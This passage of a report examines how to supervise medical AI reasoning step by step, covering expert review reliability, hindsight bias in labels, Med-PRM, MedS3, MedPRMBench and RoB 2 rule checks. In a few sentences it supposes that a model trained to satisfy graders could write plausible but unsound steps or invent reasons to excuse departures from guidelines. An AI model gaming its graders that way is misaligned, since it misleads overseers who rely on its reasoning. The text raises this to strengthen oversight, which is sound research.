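Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that 12 reviews are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 when the reliability of a single review ($R$) is 0.25, roughly the level for preventable deaths. By the same formula, judging the overall quality of one emergency admission would take about 34 reviews, and counting its errors would take about 150.

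Averaging across patients takes much less effort. Bion and colleagues estimated that reviewing 50 records from a hospital once each gave a reliability of 0.85 for its overall quality of care. Similarly, expert review could show which of two models reasons better over many cases but still be too noisy to determine whether a single step in one trace is acceptable. Process supervision requires judgments of individual steps, although training on many noisy labels may average out some of the error.

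Bion and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers who discussed their differences achieved only an "illusory" gain in reliability. Two reviewers may agree on a score after talking, but another pair might settle on a different one. The Royal College of Physicians still uses discussion when hospitals invite it to review their care. Where possible, at least two reviewers grade each case independently and then meet to agree on the grades, according to the College's *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024). The meeting may catch something that one reviewer overlooked, but the grades given beforehand are more useful for measuring reliability.

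A more serious limit is that averaging removes only the errors that differ between reviewers. If every reviewer knows that the patient suffered permanent harm, they may all mark the care down, and their average will be precise but too low. The 31-point shift among anaesthetists remained after averaging over many reviewers.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers addresses that shared error directly. Caplan's experiment suggests how much knowing the outcome could change a rating, but it didn't include a version with no outcome, so we can't tell which of the two ratings reviewers would have given without one. Hiding the outcome is harder with real records. Bion and colleagues gave reviewers only the first seven days of each stay, but half the patients had left hospital within about two days, so reviewers would often have seen how the stay ended.

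### Labels from experts who know the answer

Suppose an expert labels a model's reasoning about the man who became short of breath 12 days after a hip replacement. The model ranks a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) above pneumonia because of the recent surgery and the swollen calf. This step looks excellent if the expert's answer sheet lists pulmonary embolism, but the expert may mark it as a mistake if the sheet lists pneumonia, even though the model had the same facts in both cases.

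A process reward model trained on such labels would learn to predict which steps lead to the listed answer. The developer would have paid experts for process supervision but obtained something close to outcome supervision. Model judges may have the same weakness, including those given the correct answer when they label steps, as in Med-PRM.

The studies of outcome bias don't show how large this effect would be for reasoning traces, because their participants judged whole decisions, which usually left room for opinion. An expert who sees that a model has misread a potassium level will probably mark the step wrong whether or not the final answer is correct. Outcome bias is a greater danger for steps that weigh evidence or choose between reasonable options, where professional judgment is most needed.

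A developer could measure the effect by copying Caplan's design. Two groups of experts would label identical steps, with one group believing that the trace ended in the right diagnosis and the other believing that it did not. Any consistent difference between their labels would come from that belief.

### When the outcome is good evidence

Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome can also be evidence about the reasoning, depending on what the reviewer knows. If the reviewer knows everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, the result adds nothing. The students already knew that the bypass operation had an 8% risk, so they learned nothing new about it from the patient's death. But if the decision maker had information that the reviewer lacks, a bad result is a reason to suspect that the decision maker ignored a warning.

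Suppose half of all doctors are careful and diagnose a certain type of case correctly 80% of the time, while the careless half are right 50% of the time. After one wrong diagnosis, the probability that a doctor is careful is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.29$$

The probability that the doctor is careful was 0.5 before the result, so one result is informative, but condemning every doctor after one error would often mean condemning careful ones. A longer record is more useful. A doctor who gets eight out of ten such cases right has a 0.87 probability of being careful.

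Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them. That is a strong reason to keep considering outcomes when overseeing AI. A model trained to satisfy graders may learn to write steps that look sound but aren't, and a run of wrong answers could reveal flaws that graders miss in the text.

A reviewer can also use the outcome to decide where to look. After learning that the patient had a clot, the reviewer might reread the notes and find that the doctor never examined the swollen calf. That criticism is legitimate because the doctor could have examined the calf at the time. Saying that the doctor should have known it was a clot is legitimate only if the reviewer can point to evidence that was available then.

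An overseer could ask experts to label each step before they see the answer, and then reveal it. The experts could then change a label only by naming a fact or rule that the model had, or should have looked for, when it wrote the step. Keeping both sets of labels would show how often the answer exposed a real fault and how often it only changed an expert's mind.

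## Can clinical guidelines judge each step during training?

A reviewer who knows how a case ended may let the ending affect the verdict. Clinical guidelines can't be influenced in this way, because professional societies and health authorities write them before the patient arrives. They recommend what doctors should generally do about a condition, and a developer can have a model compare each step of a reasoning trace with them for much less than it costs to employ doctors. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on medical exam questions and simulated diagnoses. Its system chose more right answers than earlier systems of its size, but the model that labelled the reasoning steps could see the correct answer, so hindsight may have affected its labels.

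### How Med-PRM works

Med-PRM trains a process reward model in four stages and then uses it to choose among answers:

1. A language model writes 16 reasoning traces for each of 11,678 questions.
2. A search program finds relevant passages in clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, a clinical reference library and a collection on rare diseases.
3. A large model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the question, the passages, the correct answer and a trace, and marks each step 1 or 0. All the labels together cost about $20.
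4. A small model with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, learns to predict those marks from the question, passages and trace, without the correct answer.
5. To answer a new question, a model writes 64 traces and the trained scorer rates their steps. Each trace gets the score of its weakest step.

The system can then pick the highest-scoring trace or take a weighted vote, adding up the scores of all the traces that reach the same answer. Suppose three traces end in "pneumonia", with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one ends in "blood clot", with a score of 0.9. Picking the highest-scoring trace gives "blood clot", but the weighted vote gives "pneumonia", by 1.3 to 0.9.

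In one training example, a woman with an overactive thyroid has double vision and bulging eyes. The first two steps of the trace correctly connect her eye symptoms with thyroid disease. Step 5 attributes the double vision to overactive nerves, which leads to the wrong answer. According to a retrieved passage, double vision comes from a different process that occurs only in Graves' disease. Gemini accepted the first two steps and rejected step 5, as the medical annotators did.

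### Judging a step by where it leads

The main alternative doesn't consult any medical source. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MedS3*, used the automatic labels common in mathematics, where the value of step $i$ is the share of a model's continuations from it that reach the right answer:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations, $a_j$ is the answer that continuation $j$ reaches, $a^*$ is the correct answer, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two of five continuations are right, the step is worth 0.4. MedS3 then adjusts this value using the values of the steps that follow.

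A step's score depends on the model's ability as well as on the step itself. Suppose the first step in a trace about the man with the hip replacement is that a swollen calf after surgery makes a clot more likely. That is sound, but if a weak model then reaches the correct answer in only one of eight continuations and answers "pneumonia" in the rest, the step scores 0.125. A harder question also lowers the score of every early step, even a good one.

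Some developers instead accept a step if any continuation reaches the right answer. This rule can accept far too many steps, because eight random guesses on a question with four options would include the right one 90% of the time. The rule still rejects a sound step if the model makes the same mistake in every continuation.

The published version of *MedS3* tries to catch wrong steps that happen to lead to right answers. If a step has a lower value than the one before it, its label becomes

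$$y_i = \lceil v_i - \max(0,\, v_{i-1} - v_{i+1}) \rceil$$

where the outer brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Other steps simply have their value rounded up. If three steps in a row have values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the middle one comes to 0.3 − 0.6, or −0.3, which rounds up to 0, so the step counts as wrong. If the value had recovered to 0.9 at the third step, the middle step would have counted as right. The revision doesn't help a sound step that no continuation turns into a right answer, because its value is 0 to begin with.

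Yun and colleagues compared both kinds of label with medical annotators' verdicts on 180 steps. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. The hard questions are those Llama answered correctly less than 10% of the time.

| How the step got its label | Correlation, easier questions | Correlation, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with retrieved passages | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Share of continuations that were right | 0.64 | 0.34 |
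| Any continuation right | 0.70 | 0.31 |

One would expect the drop on hard questions if continuation labeling scores sound early steps too low. But the test was small, with steps from only six questions. The annotators were two senior medical students and one physician with four years' experience, who settled their disagreements. The comparison also covers only Gemini's labels, not the scores of the small model trained on them.

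### How much do the step scores add?

Llama averaged 64.76% on seven medical tests when it answered once. With Med-PRM the average rose to 73.50%, compared with 71.06% for MedS3. But most of the gain didn't need a scorer at all. Taking the most common of Llama's 64 answers already gave 70.03%. The table shows what different scorers added when they chose among answers from the same Llama model:

| Scorer | Picking the best trace | Weighted vote |
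|---|---|---|
| Trained on the share of right continuations | 68.99% | 70.99% |
| Trained on whether any continuation was right | 67.49% | 70.64% |
| MedS3 | 68.79% | 70.91% |
| Med-PRM | 72.39% | 72.67% |

Of the 8.74-point gain, 5.27 points came from simple voting and 2.64 from the step scores. The remaining 0.83 came from also training the answering model on traces that Med-PRM rated highly. When they had to pick one trace, the three scorers trained on continuations did worse than simple voting. Med-PRM did better, which is an advantage in open-ended diagnosis, where there may be no common answer to vote for.

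The guidelines explain only part of the improvement. Yun and colleagues also trained a version without retrieved passages, in which a large model judged the steps from its own knowledge. This version already beat the scorers trained on continuations, and adding the passages improved it further. They report these results only in a chart, without exact figures. Since the passages also came from textbooks and other references, the experiment can't separate the effect of guidelines from that of medical text in general.

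Larger models of the time scored higher without Med-PRM. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which supplied the labels, averaged 81.56% on the same tests, DeepSeek-R1 86.28% and OpenAI's o4-mini 87.14%. Med-PRM is therefore mainly a way to improve a small model, which could still matter to a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers.

All seven tests grade final answers. A scorer could improve these results by recognizing traces heading toward a plausible answer, even if it were poor at telling which steps were sound.

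### The labelling model sees the answer

The published labelling prompt describes the solutions Gemini is assessing as "wrong solutions" and instructs it to give 0 to any explanation that doesn't match the correct answer. The retrieved passages also depend on the correct answer, because during training the search program used a trace that had reached it. Gemini had explicit instructions to mark explanations by the correct answer, whereas the anaesthetists who rated identical care differently had only learned how badly the patient was hurt.

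There is a reasonable case for showing Gemini the correct answer. It gets about 12% of questions wrong in MedQA, the main source of training questions, so without the answer it would sometimes reject sound steps and approve faulty ones. It also accepted the first two steps in the thyroid case, although the answer it was given showed that the trace's conclusion was wrong. But a single example can't show how often it accepted early steps in such traces.

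Testing the effect would be cheap. At the original price, Gemini could label the same traces again without the answer for about $20.

### Can these scorers find a faulty step?

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested step scoring in *MedPRMBench*. They took 6,500 medical questions, each with a sound reasoning trace, and planted errors of 14 types in a copy of each trace. Physicians reviewed the results. A good scorer has to catch the planted errors without flagging the sound steps.

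| Scorer | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Meditron3-8B, a medical model | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' own scorer | 75.7% | 95.2% |

Med-PRM catches most errors because it rejects most steps. In a nine-step trace with one error, it would flag about five sound steps as well as the faulty one. These false flags matter less when it ranks 64 traces, because it only has to score the better ones higher, but a doctor who had to check every flag would soon stop trusting it. Yun and colleagues trained Med-PRM to read retrieved passages, so a test without those passages would understate its ability.

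Wu and colleagues trained their own scorer, also with 8 billion parameters, on other questions with errors planted in the same way, which gives it an advantage on this test. The wording of the planted errors also gave some of them away. A simple program given one step at a time, without the question, ranked a faulty step as more suspect than a sound one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors that a model makes naturally might be harder to spot.

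The physicians' review improved the training. Over three runs, the scorer caught 76.7% of faulty steps when trained on reviewed labels and 70.1% when trained on unreviewed ones. The share of fully sound traces it wrongly flagged was also lower with reviewed labels, at 2.1% compared with 5.6%. Medical knowledge seems necessary too, because a scorer trained on the human labels in PRM800K, a mathematics dataset, caught only 4.7% of the clinical errors.

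A scorer that is good at finding faulty steps may hardly improve the final answers. When Wu and colleagues used their scorer to weight the votes among 64 answers, accuracy rose by only 0.24 to 1.10 points over simple voting, and only one of the six differences was statistically significant. Picking the trace it scored highest did worse than simple voting in five of the six comparisons. A gain in right answers, such as Med-PRM's, is also weak evidence that a scorer judges steps well.

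The trained scorer caught 97.5% of numerical errors but only 68.8% of missed safety checks, such as failing to ask whether a patient can safely take a drug. It did worst on skipped prerequisites, where the trace leaves out a necessary earlier step, and caught 53.4% of them. Both kinds of error are mostly omissions, like the housing agency's failure to mention Ms. Roy's falls. Adding traces with missed safety checks to the training data raised the share of those errors that the scorer caught by 20 percentage points, but also raised the rate of false alarms on sound traces by 1.6 points.

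### Giving omissions a step of their own

A project on clinical notes found a simple way to mark what is absent. Many hospitals use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check the assessment and plan in such notes. Physicians helped them decide what should count as a step:

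- the description of each medical problem;
- each sentence about that problem;
- a check, after each problem, that its assessment and plan are complete;
- a check that the whole note is complete;
- a final verdict on the note.

The completeness checks let the scorer record omissions, such as a scan missing from the note. Without them, a short note with no false sentences could earn a perfect score.

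Clinical experts who had read AI-written notes identified three common errors: misstating something from the conversation, introducing something nobody mentioned, and being too vague to help. The researchers added a fourth, incompleteness, by deleting sentences or whole problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the false and vague sentences, physicians on the team inspected them, and a program swapped them into good notes.

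On 80 consultations, the trained model picked the error-free note over flawed versions 98.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was much worse at predicting which of three notes physicians preferred, choosing correctly 56.2% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.0%, a difference of only five cases. Errors of the kind a model has trained on are evidently much easier for it to recognize than what makes a doctor prefer one accurate note to another.

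The scorer checks a note against the conversation rather than against medical knowledge, so a note that accurately records a doctor prescribing the wrong drug should score well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the steps and errors would also need changing for other specialties, because the format they used came from a panel of internal medicine physicians.

### Where guidelines make poor criteria

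A guideline could supply the medical standard that the note checker lacks, but guidelines deal with typical patients. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) argues that guidelines are meant to set generic professional standards and don't describe the best treatment for a particular person. Clinicians routinely have to resolve conflicts between guidelines, new evidence and their own experience.

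The problem is clearest in patients with several illnesses. More than half of people aged 65 and over have at least two conditions, according to research cited in *CLIMB* (2026). *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (Boyd et al., 2005) applies the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five chronic conditions, including diabetes and lung disease. Following them would require her to take 12 medicines, with a risk of harmful interactions. A marker that compares each step with one guideline at a time could approve all 12 prescriptions, because the danger comes from combining them.

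Guidelines also go out of date. Med-PRM's scorer reads retrieved passages, so developers can replace outdated ones without retraining it. But the scorer was also trained on labels that Gemini based on the older advice, so it may still give high scores to steps that doctors have since abandoned. Reviewing an old case raises the opposite problem, because a fair marker would need the guideline in force when the doctor made the decision.

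Some recommendations are also too vague to judge a step by. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) suggests that turning guidelines into computer rules could help find the vague ones, because they tend to produce missing or badly translated rules.

### When a doctor has good reason to depart from the guideline

Suppose a guideline recommends a drug that patients take three times a day. A woman with memory loss lives alone, and a nurse visits her each morning. A slightly less effective drug needs only one dose a day. Three traces might handle her case like this:

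| What the trace recommends | Marker who checks only for agreement | Marker who also reads the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended drug, with no mention of her memory | Accept | Fault: it ignores whether she can take the drug |
| The daily drug, because the nurse can give it each morning | Reject | Accept: a fact about the patient justifies the change |
| The daily drug, with no reason | Reject | Fault: it does not justify the change |

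Training on the first marker's verdicts would teach a model to ignore the patient's circumstances. Some recent evaluations use criteria close to that marker's. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) instructs its model judge to fail a response on any of several grounds, one of which is contradicting the guideline.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) makes finer distinctions, grading deviations by how much they matter. Failing to order oxygen for a patient with a documented low oxygen level counts as at least a moderate deviation because it materially compromises care, while adding a harmless treatment with no proven benefit is only a minor one. This keeps a good answer from failing over small differences. But the size of a deviation doesn't show whether the doctor had a good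 reason for it, and a large deviation can be right for an unusual patient.

*MedGuideX* (2026) uses a judge to check whether a model's response applied the correct guideline rule to the patient's facts, including any threshold or exception. A model writes each test case in three versions. In one, a changed fact leaves the recommended action the same, and in another, a changed fact alters it. This is a good step-level criterion because a model that has only memorized the usual treatment will fail when the new facts call for a different one. The judge still treats the guideline as the authority, so it can't credit an exception that the guideline's writers never considered.

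The training method GUIDER uses guidelines as process supervision and allows several valid paths to the same decision. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) reports that it improved both answer accuracy and guideline adherence compared with training on answers alone. Accuracy and adherence behaved as distinct objectives, which is a good reason to report them separately. One weakness of GUIDER is that the model in training helps produce the guideline paths that the reward relies on, so errors in its interpretation of a guideline can enter the reward.

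Clinicians' decisions to depart from a recommendation could provide another kind of label. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases in which a clinician overrides an AI's recommendation, treating the clinician as the teacher instead of assuming the override was a mistake. This could capture practical knowledge that no guideline contains, such as which patients can't manage three doses a day. But clinicians also override good advice out of habit or haste, so a developer would need to know the reason for each override.

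If a model can excuse any departure from a guideline by stating a reason, it can learn during training to invent one whenever the guideline is inconvenient. An overseer could require the trace to name the recommendation, the fact about the patient that makes it unsuitable, and the alternative. A marker can then check that fact against the patient's record. Paired cases like those in *MedGuideX* would provide a further test. In a second version of the case where the woman's memory is good and nothing else differs, the model should choose the recommended drug.

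## What happens when the standard is a fixed set of rules?

Clinical guidelines leave doctors to decide whether a recommendation suits the patient. Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical research, has a stricter standard for the narrower task of judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. Its tool, RoB 2 (for "risk of bias"), sets out the questions to answer, the permitted answers and the rating that each combination of answers produces. A program can therefore check whether a model followed the rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) used such checks to train a small model, and the model's ratings improved. But the rules don't supply the answers to the questions, and trained reviewers often answer them differently.

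### How RoB 2 turns answers into a rating

A reviewer applies RoB 2 to one result of one trial, such as the effect of a drug on pain after six weeks. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, divide the possible problems into five domains:

| Domain | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Randomization | Staff could predict the next patient's group and chose whom to enrol |
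| 2. Deviations from the intended treatment | Patients who knew they were in the control group sought the treatment elsewhere |
| 3. Missing outcome data | The sickest patients dropped out |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | The people measuring pain knew who had received the drug |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | The researchers ran several analyses and published the most favourable |

Each domain has three to seven "signalling questions", with 22 in total. The reviewer answers each one with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information, and some questions apply only after certain earlier answers. A decision map then converts the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for the domain. "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same effect on the rating.

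The overall rating is normally that of the worst domain, much as a reasoning trace can be scored by its weakest step. But reviewers can decide that "some concerns" in several domains add up to high risk, and they can override any proposed rating if they give a reason.

### One domain for an invented trial

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people with back pain to weekly yoga classes or an information leaflet. The protocol tells the leaflet group not to take up yoga, but 15 of them are disappointed with the leaflet and join a class elsewhere. The researchers still analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned. A reviewer who wants to know the effect of being assigned to yoga might complete domain 2 like this:

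| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 2.1 Did participants know their group? | Yes |
| 2.2 Did the staff know? | Yes |
| 2.3 Did the trial itself lead to departures from the intended treatment? | Probably yes |
| 2.4 Were these likely to affect the outcome? | Probably yes |
| 2.5 Were they balanced between the groups? | No |
| 2.6 Was the analysis appropriate? | Yes |
| 2.7 If not, could that have changed the result substantially? | Not applicable |

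In the decision map in Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, the first five questions form one part and the last two form another. The domain gets the worse of the two parts' ratings. Here the first part is high risk and the second is low, so the domain is high risk.

Another reviewer might point out that people with back pain often try yoga anyway. Question 2.3 covers only departures that the trial caused, so this reviewer answers "probably no", skips 2.4 and 2.5, and rates the domain low risk. A third reviewer, who sees no explanation in the report for why the 15 people joined a class, answers "no information" and rates the domain "some concerns". All three reviewers followed the rules, and between them they gave every possible rating.

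The guidance narrows such choices but can't remove them. For instance, if a report doesn't describe how the researchers randomized patients, the usual answer is "no information". But if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and the journal has a strict word limit, the suggested answer is "probably yes". For question 2.7, Higgins and colleagues explain that no precise rule is possible, because wrongly analysing even fewer than 5% of participants could matter if the outcome is rare.

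### Rewarding a model for each step

Pronesti and colleagues gave a model the full text of a trial and asked it to assess one type of bias at a time. They used nine types, mostly taken from Cochrane's older tool, with decision rules in the style of RoB 2. The model has to write its reasoning as a series of named steps, choose a label for each from a fixed list, and then give a rating. A program compares the names, labels and rating with reference answers. The total reward is

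$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( w^{n}_t s^{n}_t + w^{l}_t s^{l}_t \right) + r_{\text{label}}$$

where $s^{n}_t$ is the score for choosing the right step at position $t$, $s^{l}_t$ is the score for its label, the $w$ terms are weights fixed in advance, and $r_{\text{label}}$ rewards the right final rating.

Assessing randomization, for example, takes four steps: checking whether the report describes it, whether the method was random, whether anyone could predict the sequence, and whether the groups differed at the start. If each step name and each label is worth half a point and the final rating is worth 1, a perfect trace scores 5. A model that correctly rates the trial low risk but wrongly labels the sequence "predictable" scores 4.5, though it would get full marks if only the final rating counted.

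They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with and without the step rewards. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and weight each risk level equally.

| Test set | Untrained | Trained on the rating only | Trained on steps and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 31.6 | 70.2 | 76.7 |
| RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | 34.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| RoBBR, other reviews | 34.5 | 45.1 | 47.2 |

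The step rewards added 6.5 points on CochraneForest, which comes from the same research group as most of the training data. On the other two sets they added only 0.5 and 2.1 points, and a gain of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from rewarding the final rating.

Two further experiments help to explain the 6.5-point gain. Rewarding the model only for naming the right steps and for its final rating gave a score of 71.8, so most of the gain came from checking the step names. When Pronesti and colleagues kept all the step rewards but removed the reward for the final rating, the score fell to 35.3, barely above the untrained model's, so the step checks were useful alongside outcome supervision but couldn't replace it.

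They also tried step scores from model judges, again combined with the reward for the rating. Med-PRM's scorer gave 53.4 and GPT-OSS gave 56.1. The paper describes such judges as an improvement on training with the rating alone, but they did considerably worse in its own figures. Med-PRM's developers built it for medical exam questions, so this was a hard test for it.

After training with step rewards, the model's rating followed from its own step labels in 89.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% to 50.7% for three much larger untrained models. Pronesti and colleagues don't give the figure for the model trained on ratings alone, so it is unclear how much the step rewards contributed. The figures also conflict. The model was right 87.9% of the time, and both right and consistent 75.0% of the time, which would make 12.9% of its ratings right but inconsistent, more than the 10.5% that were inconsistent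 in total.

### What the program can check

A proof checker can test whether a step in a mathematical proof is valid without knowing the answer in advance. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes using the proof checker Lean to reward single steps, which in most settings worked better than rewarding only finished proofs. Pronesti and colleagues' program, by contrast, can check that "unpredictable" matches the reference label but can't determine from the trial whether anyone could have predicted the sequence.

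Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, produced the reference labels. Its prompt included the published rating and an instruction to write steps that justified that rating. As with Med-PRM, the labelling model was therefore given the answer, and it may have adjusted its account of the trial to fit. Two master's students checked 20 of the labelled traces and accepted 96.7% of the labels. This suggests that obvious mistakes were rare, but the sample was small and the students specialized in language processing rather than trial methods.

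| Part of an assessment | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| Did the model answer the required questions and skip the others? | Yes |
| Does each domain rating follow from the answers? | Yes, unless the reviewer has overridden it |
| Does the overall rating follow from the domain ratings? | Mostly, but reviewers decide when several "some concerns" add up to high risk |
| Is each answer right for this trial? | Only by comparing it with an answer someone has already given |
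| Was there a good reason to override a rating? | No |

A program that strictly enforces the map will also penalize justified overrides, just as a grader who checks only for agreement with a guideline rejects sensible exceptions.

### What does 45% consistency mean?

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested whether ten models follow the rules without special training, using LogiMed-RoB, their benchmark of 860 trials. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the branching rules 98.88% of the time, but only 45.13% of its assessments were consistent from end to end. The researchers call this a "catastrophic" effect of errors compounding over many steps.

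Each assessment has ten questions that apply only after certain earlier answers, and the model passes one if it answers "not applicable" exactly when it should. The first percentage is the share of these questions that the model passed. The second is the share of whole assessments in which the model passed all ten questions and in which all five domain ratings followed from its answers and the overall rating followed from the domain ratings. On the ten questions alone, Gemini passed all of them in 88.99% of assessments.

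Neither figure measures whether the model was right about the trial. A model could misread all the trial reports and still score 100% if its ratings followed from its mistaken answers. The consistency results cover only the RoB 2 part of the benchmark, which has 626 assessments from 201 trials. Gemini produced usable output for 554 of those assessments and was fully consistent on 250.

### One weak domain

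Most of the loss occurred between the answers and the domain ratings. Gemini's rating followed from its own answers at these rates:

| Domain | Consistent ratings |
|---|---|
| 1. Randomization | 95.13% |
| 2. Deviations from the intended treatment | 58.48% |
| 3. Missing outcome data | 87.91% |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | 97.47% |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | 99.10% |

If breaks in different domains are independent, the chance that all five ratings are consistent is

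$$0.9513 \times 0.5848 \times 0.8791 \times 0.9747 \times 0.9910 \approx 0.472$$

Gemini's observed share was 46.75%, very close to the product of its five domain rates. Without domain 2, that product would be about 81%. An assessment must pass every domain to count, so domain 2 alone limited the final figure to 58.48% at best. One weak domain therefore explains most of Gemini's fall, and errors accumulating over a long chain explain much less. This isn't true of every model. GPT 5.1's rates in the four domains other than domain 2 multiply to only about 55%, and Llama 3.3 70B failed at the first stage, with no assessment in which it followed every branching rule.

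Domain 2 may well be harder for models because it is complicated, but the benchmark's rules may also be at fault. Huang and colleagues give the example of a trial for which Gemini answered that patients and staff knew who was in which group, that the trial caused no departures from the intended treatment, and that the analysis was appropriate. Gemini rated the domain low risk. They count this as a violation because their decision map assigns "some concerns" to those answers. Cochrane's published table assigns low risk to that combination, so Gemini applied the official rule correctly.

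Many trials, including most trials of surgery or exercise, can't hide the treatment from patients, so if the program used the same rule throughout, it would have marked many correct ratings as inconsistent. However, in domain 2, the ratings that the program derived from Gemini's answers matched the published expert ratings 67.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the ratings Gemini gave directly. A badly wrong map should have made the derived ratings worse. Perhaps the printed example doesn't reflect the code, or the experts were stricter than Cochrane's map. Rerunning the public benchmark with Cochrane's table would show how much of the 45% figure depends on the program's map.

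Huang and colleagues' example of a faulty overall rating is also doubtful. Gemini gave "some concerns" in four domains and rated the overall risk as high. They treat this as an error because no single domain was high risk, but Cochrane allows it when the concerns together substantially lower confidence in the result. This affects the total very little, since Gemini's overall rating departed from Huang and colleagues' rule in only two assessments.

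### Letting the program apply the map

No model needs to apply the decision map itself. A program can take the model's answers and work out the ratings, which removes these inconsistencies entirely. Huang and colleagues tested this with eight models, comparing both kinds of domain rating with those of the published experts:

| Model | Model rates the domain directly | Program applies the map to the model's answers |
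|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT 5.1 | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.9% | 58.4% |

The weaker models gained most, which suggests that they understood the trials better than their own ratings implied. Gemini gained only about 3 points. Even when a program applied the rules without error, three in ten of Gemini's domain ratings differed from the experts', so the remaining disagreement must come mainly from Gemini's answers, the rules themselves, or experts who departed from the rules. Google has since released newer models, which may answer the questions better.

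Huang and colleagues also tried to examine the evidence behind ratings, using 659 trials that experts had assessed with Cochrane's older tool. The experts had quoted sentences to support each rating, and the models had to give both a rating and supporting sentences. In 35.5% of all cases, Gemini gave the same rating as the experts but chose sentences that overlapped too little with theirs. Huang and colleagues call these cases "blind guesses".

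The label "guessing" seems too harsh. The required overlap between the model's sentences and the experts' was at least 0.8, calculated as the number of sentences both chose divided by the number either chose. A model that picks the experts' one sentence and adds another relevant one scores 0.5, so it would count as guessing. In the published example, the question is whether missing data could have biased a trial of treatments for a skin disease. The experts' sentence gives the planned number of patients. Gemini instead chose two sentences that explain how the researchers filled in missing data and which patients they analysed, and these look more relevant than the experts' sentence.

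### How well do human reviewers agree?

Matching the experts 71% of the time is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second group of experts would match them. Minozzi and colleagues (2020) had four raters apply RoB 2 independently and found that their agreement on the overall rating was little better than chance (kappa 0.16). In later work by the same group, agreement improved after the raters practised together and used written instructions for answering the questions in that review. Cochrane suggests that review teams begin with a calibration exercise, in which everyone assesses results from about three trials and then discusses how to answer the questions.

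Agreement on single questions isn't especially high either. In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), two annotators answered 440 signalling questions about 20 trials, with a kappa of 0.40. Both used software that suggested an answer to each question, which could have brought their answers closer together. Each had a relevant graduate degree and experience with systematic reviews, so lack of training probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

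In a small user study, *AUTOFOREST* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) asked four clinical experts to reproduce parts of published Cochrane reviews. When the experts worked by hand, their risk-of-bias ratings matched the published ones 69.4% of the time. Software running Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 63.7% on its own, and the experts reached 79.2% when they corrected its output. With only four experts, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a match rate of about 70% is within the range of human disagreement.

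Low agreement has led some researchers to prefer fewer rules. The developers of ROBUST-RCT argued for a simpler tool in the BMJ in 2025. A simpler tool could save time, since a trained reviewer needs at least half an hour to apply RoB 2 to a single trial report, according to Chintalapati and colleagues. Fewer questions also give reviewers fewer chances to disagree. But a simpler form could hide the reason for a disagreement. If one reviewer of the yoga trial records only "high" and another only "low", nobody can tell that they disagree about whether people would have joined a class anyway. With RoB 2, their answers to question 2.3 show that this is where they disagree.

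For an overseer, the main benefit of a codified standard may be that it makes disagreements easy to locate. The rules specify which questions a trace must address and what follows from the answers, and a program can easily enforce both. Experts still have to read the trial to judge whether the answers are right. A program could help them decide where to look by changing each answer in turn and seeing whether the rating changes. In the yoga trial, changing the answer to question 2.3, 2.4 or 2.5 lowers the rating, while changing the answer to 2.6 makes no difference because the domain is already high risk. An expert with only a few minutes should therefore look at the 15 people who joined a class.

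## Does a well-argued answer show how the decision was reached?

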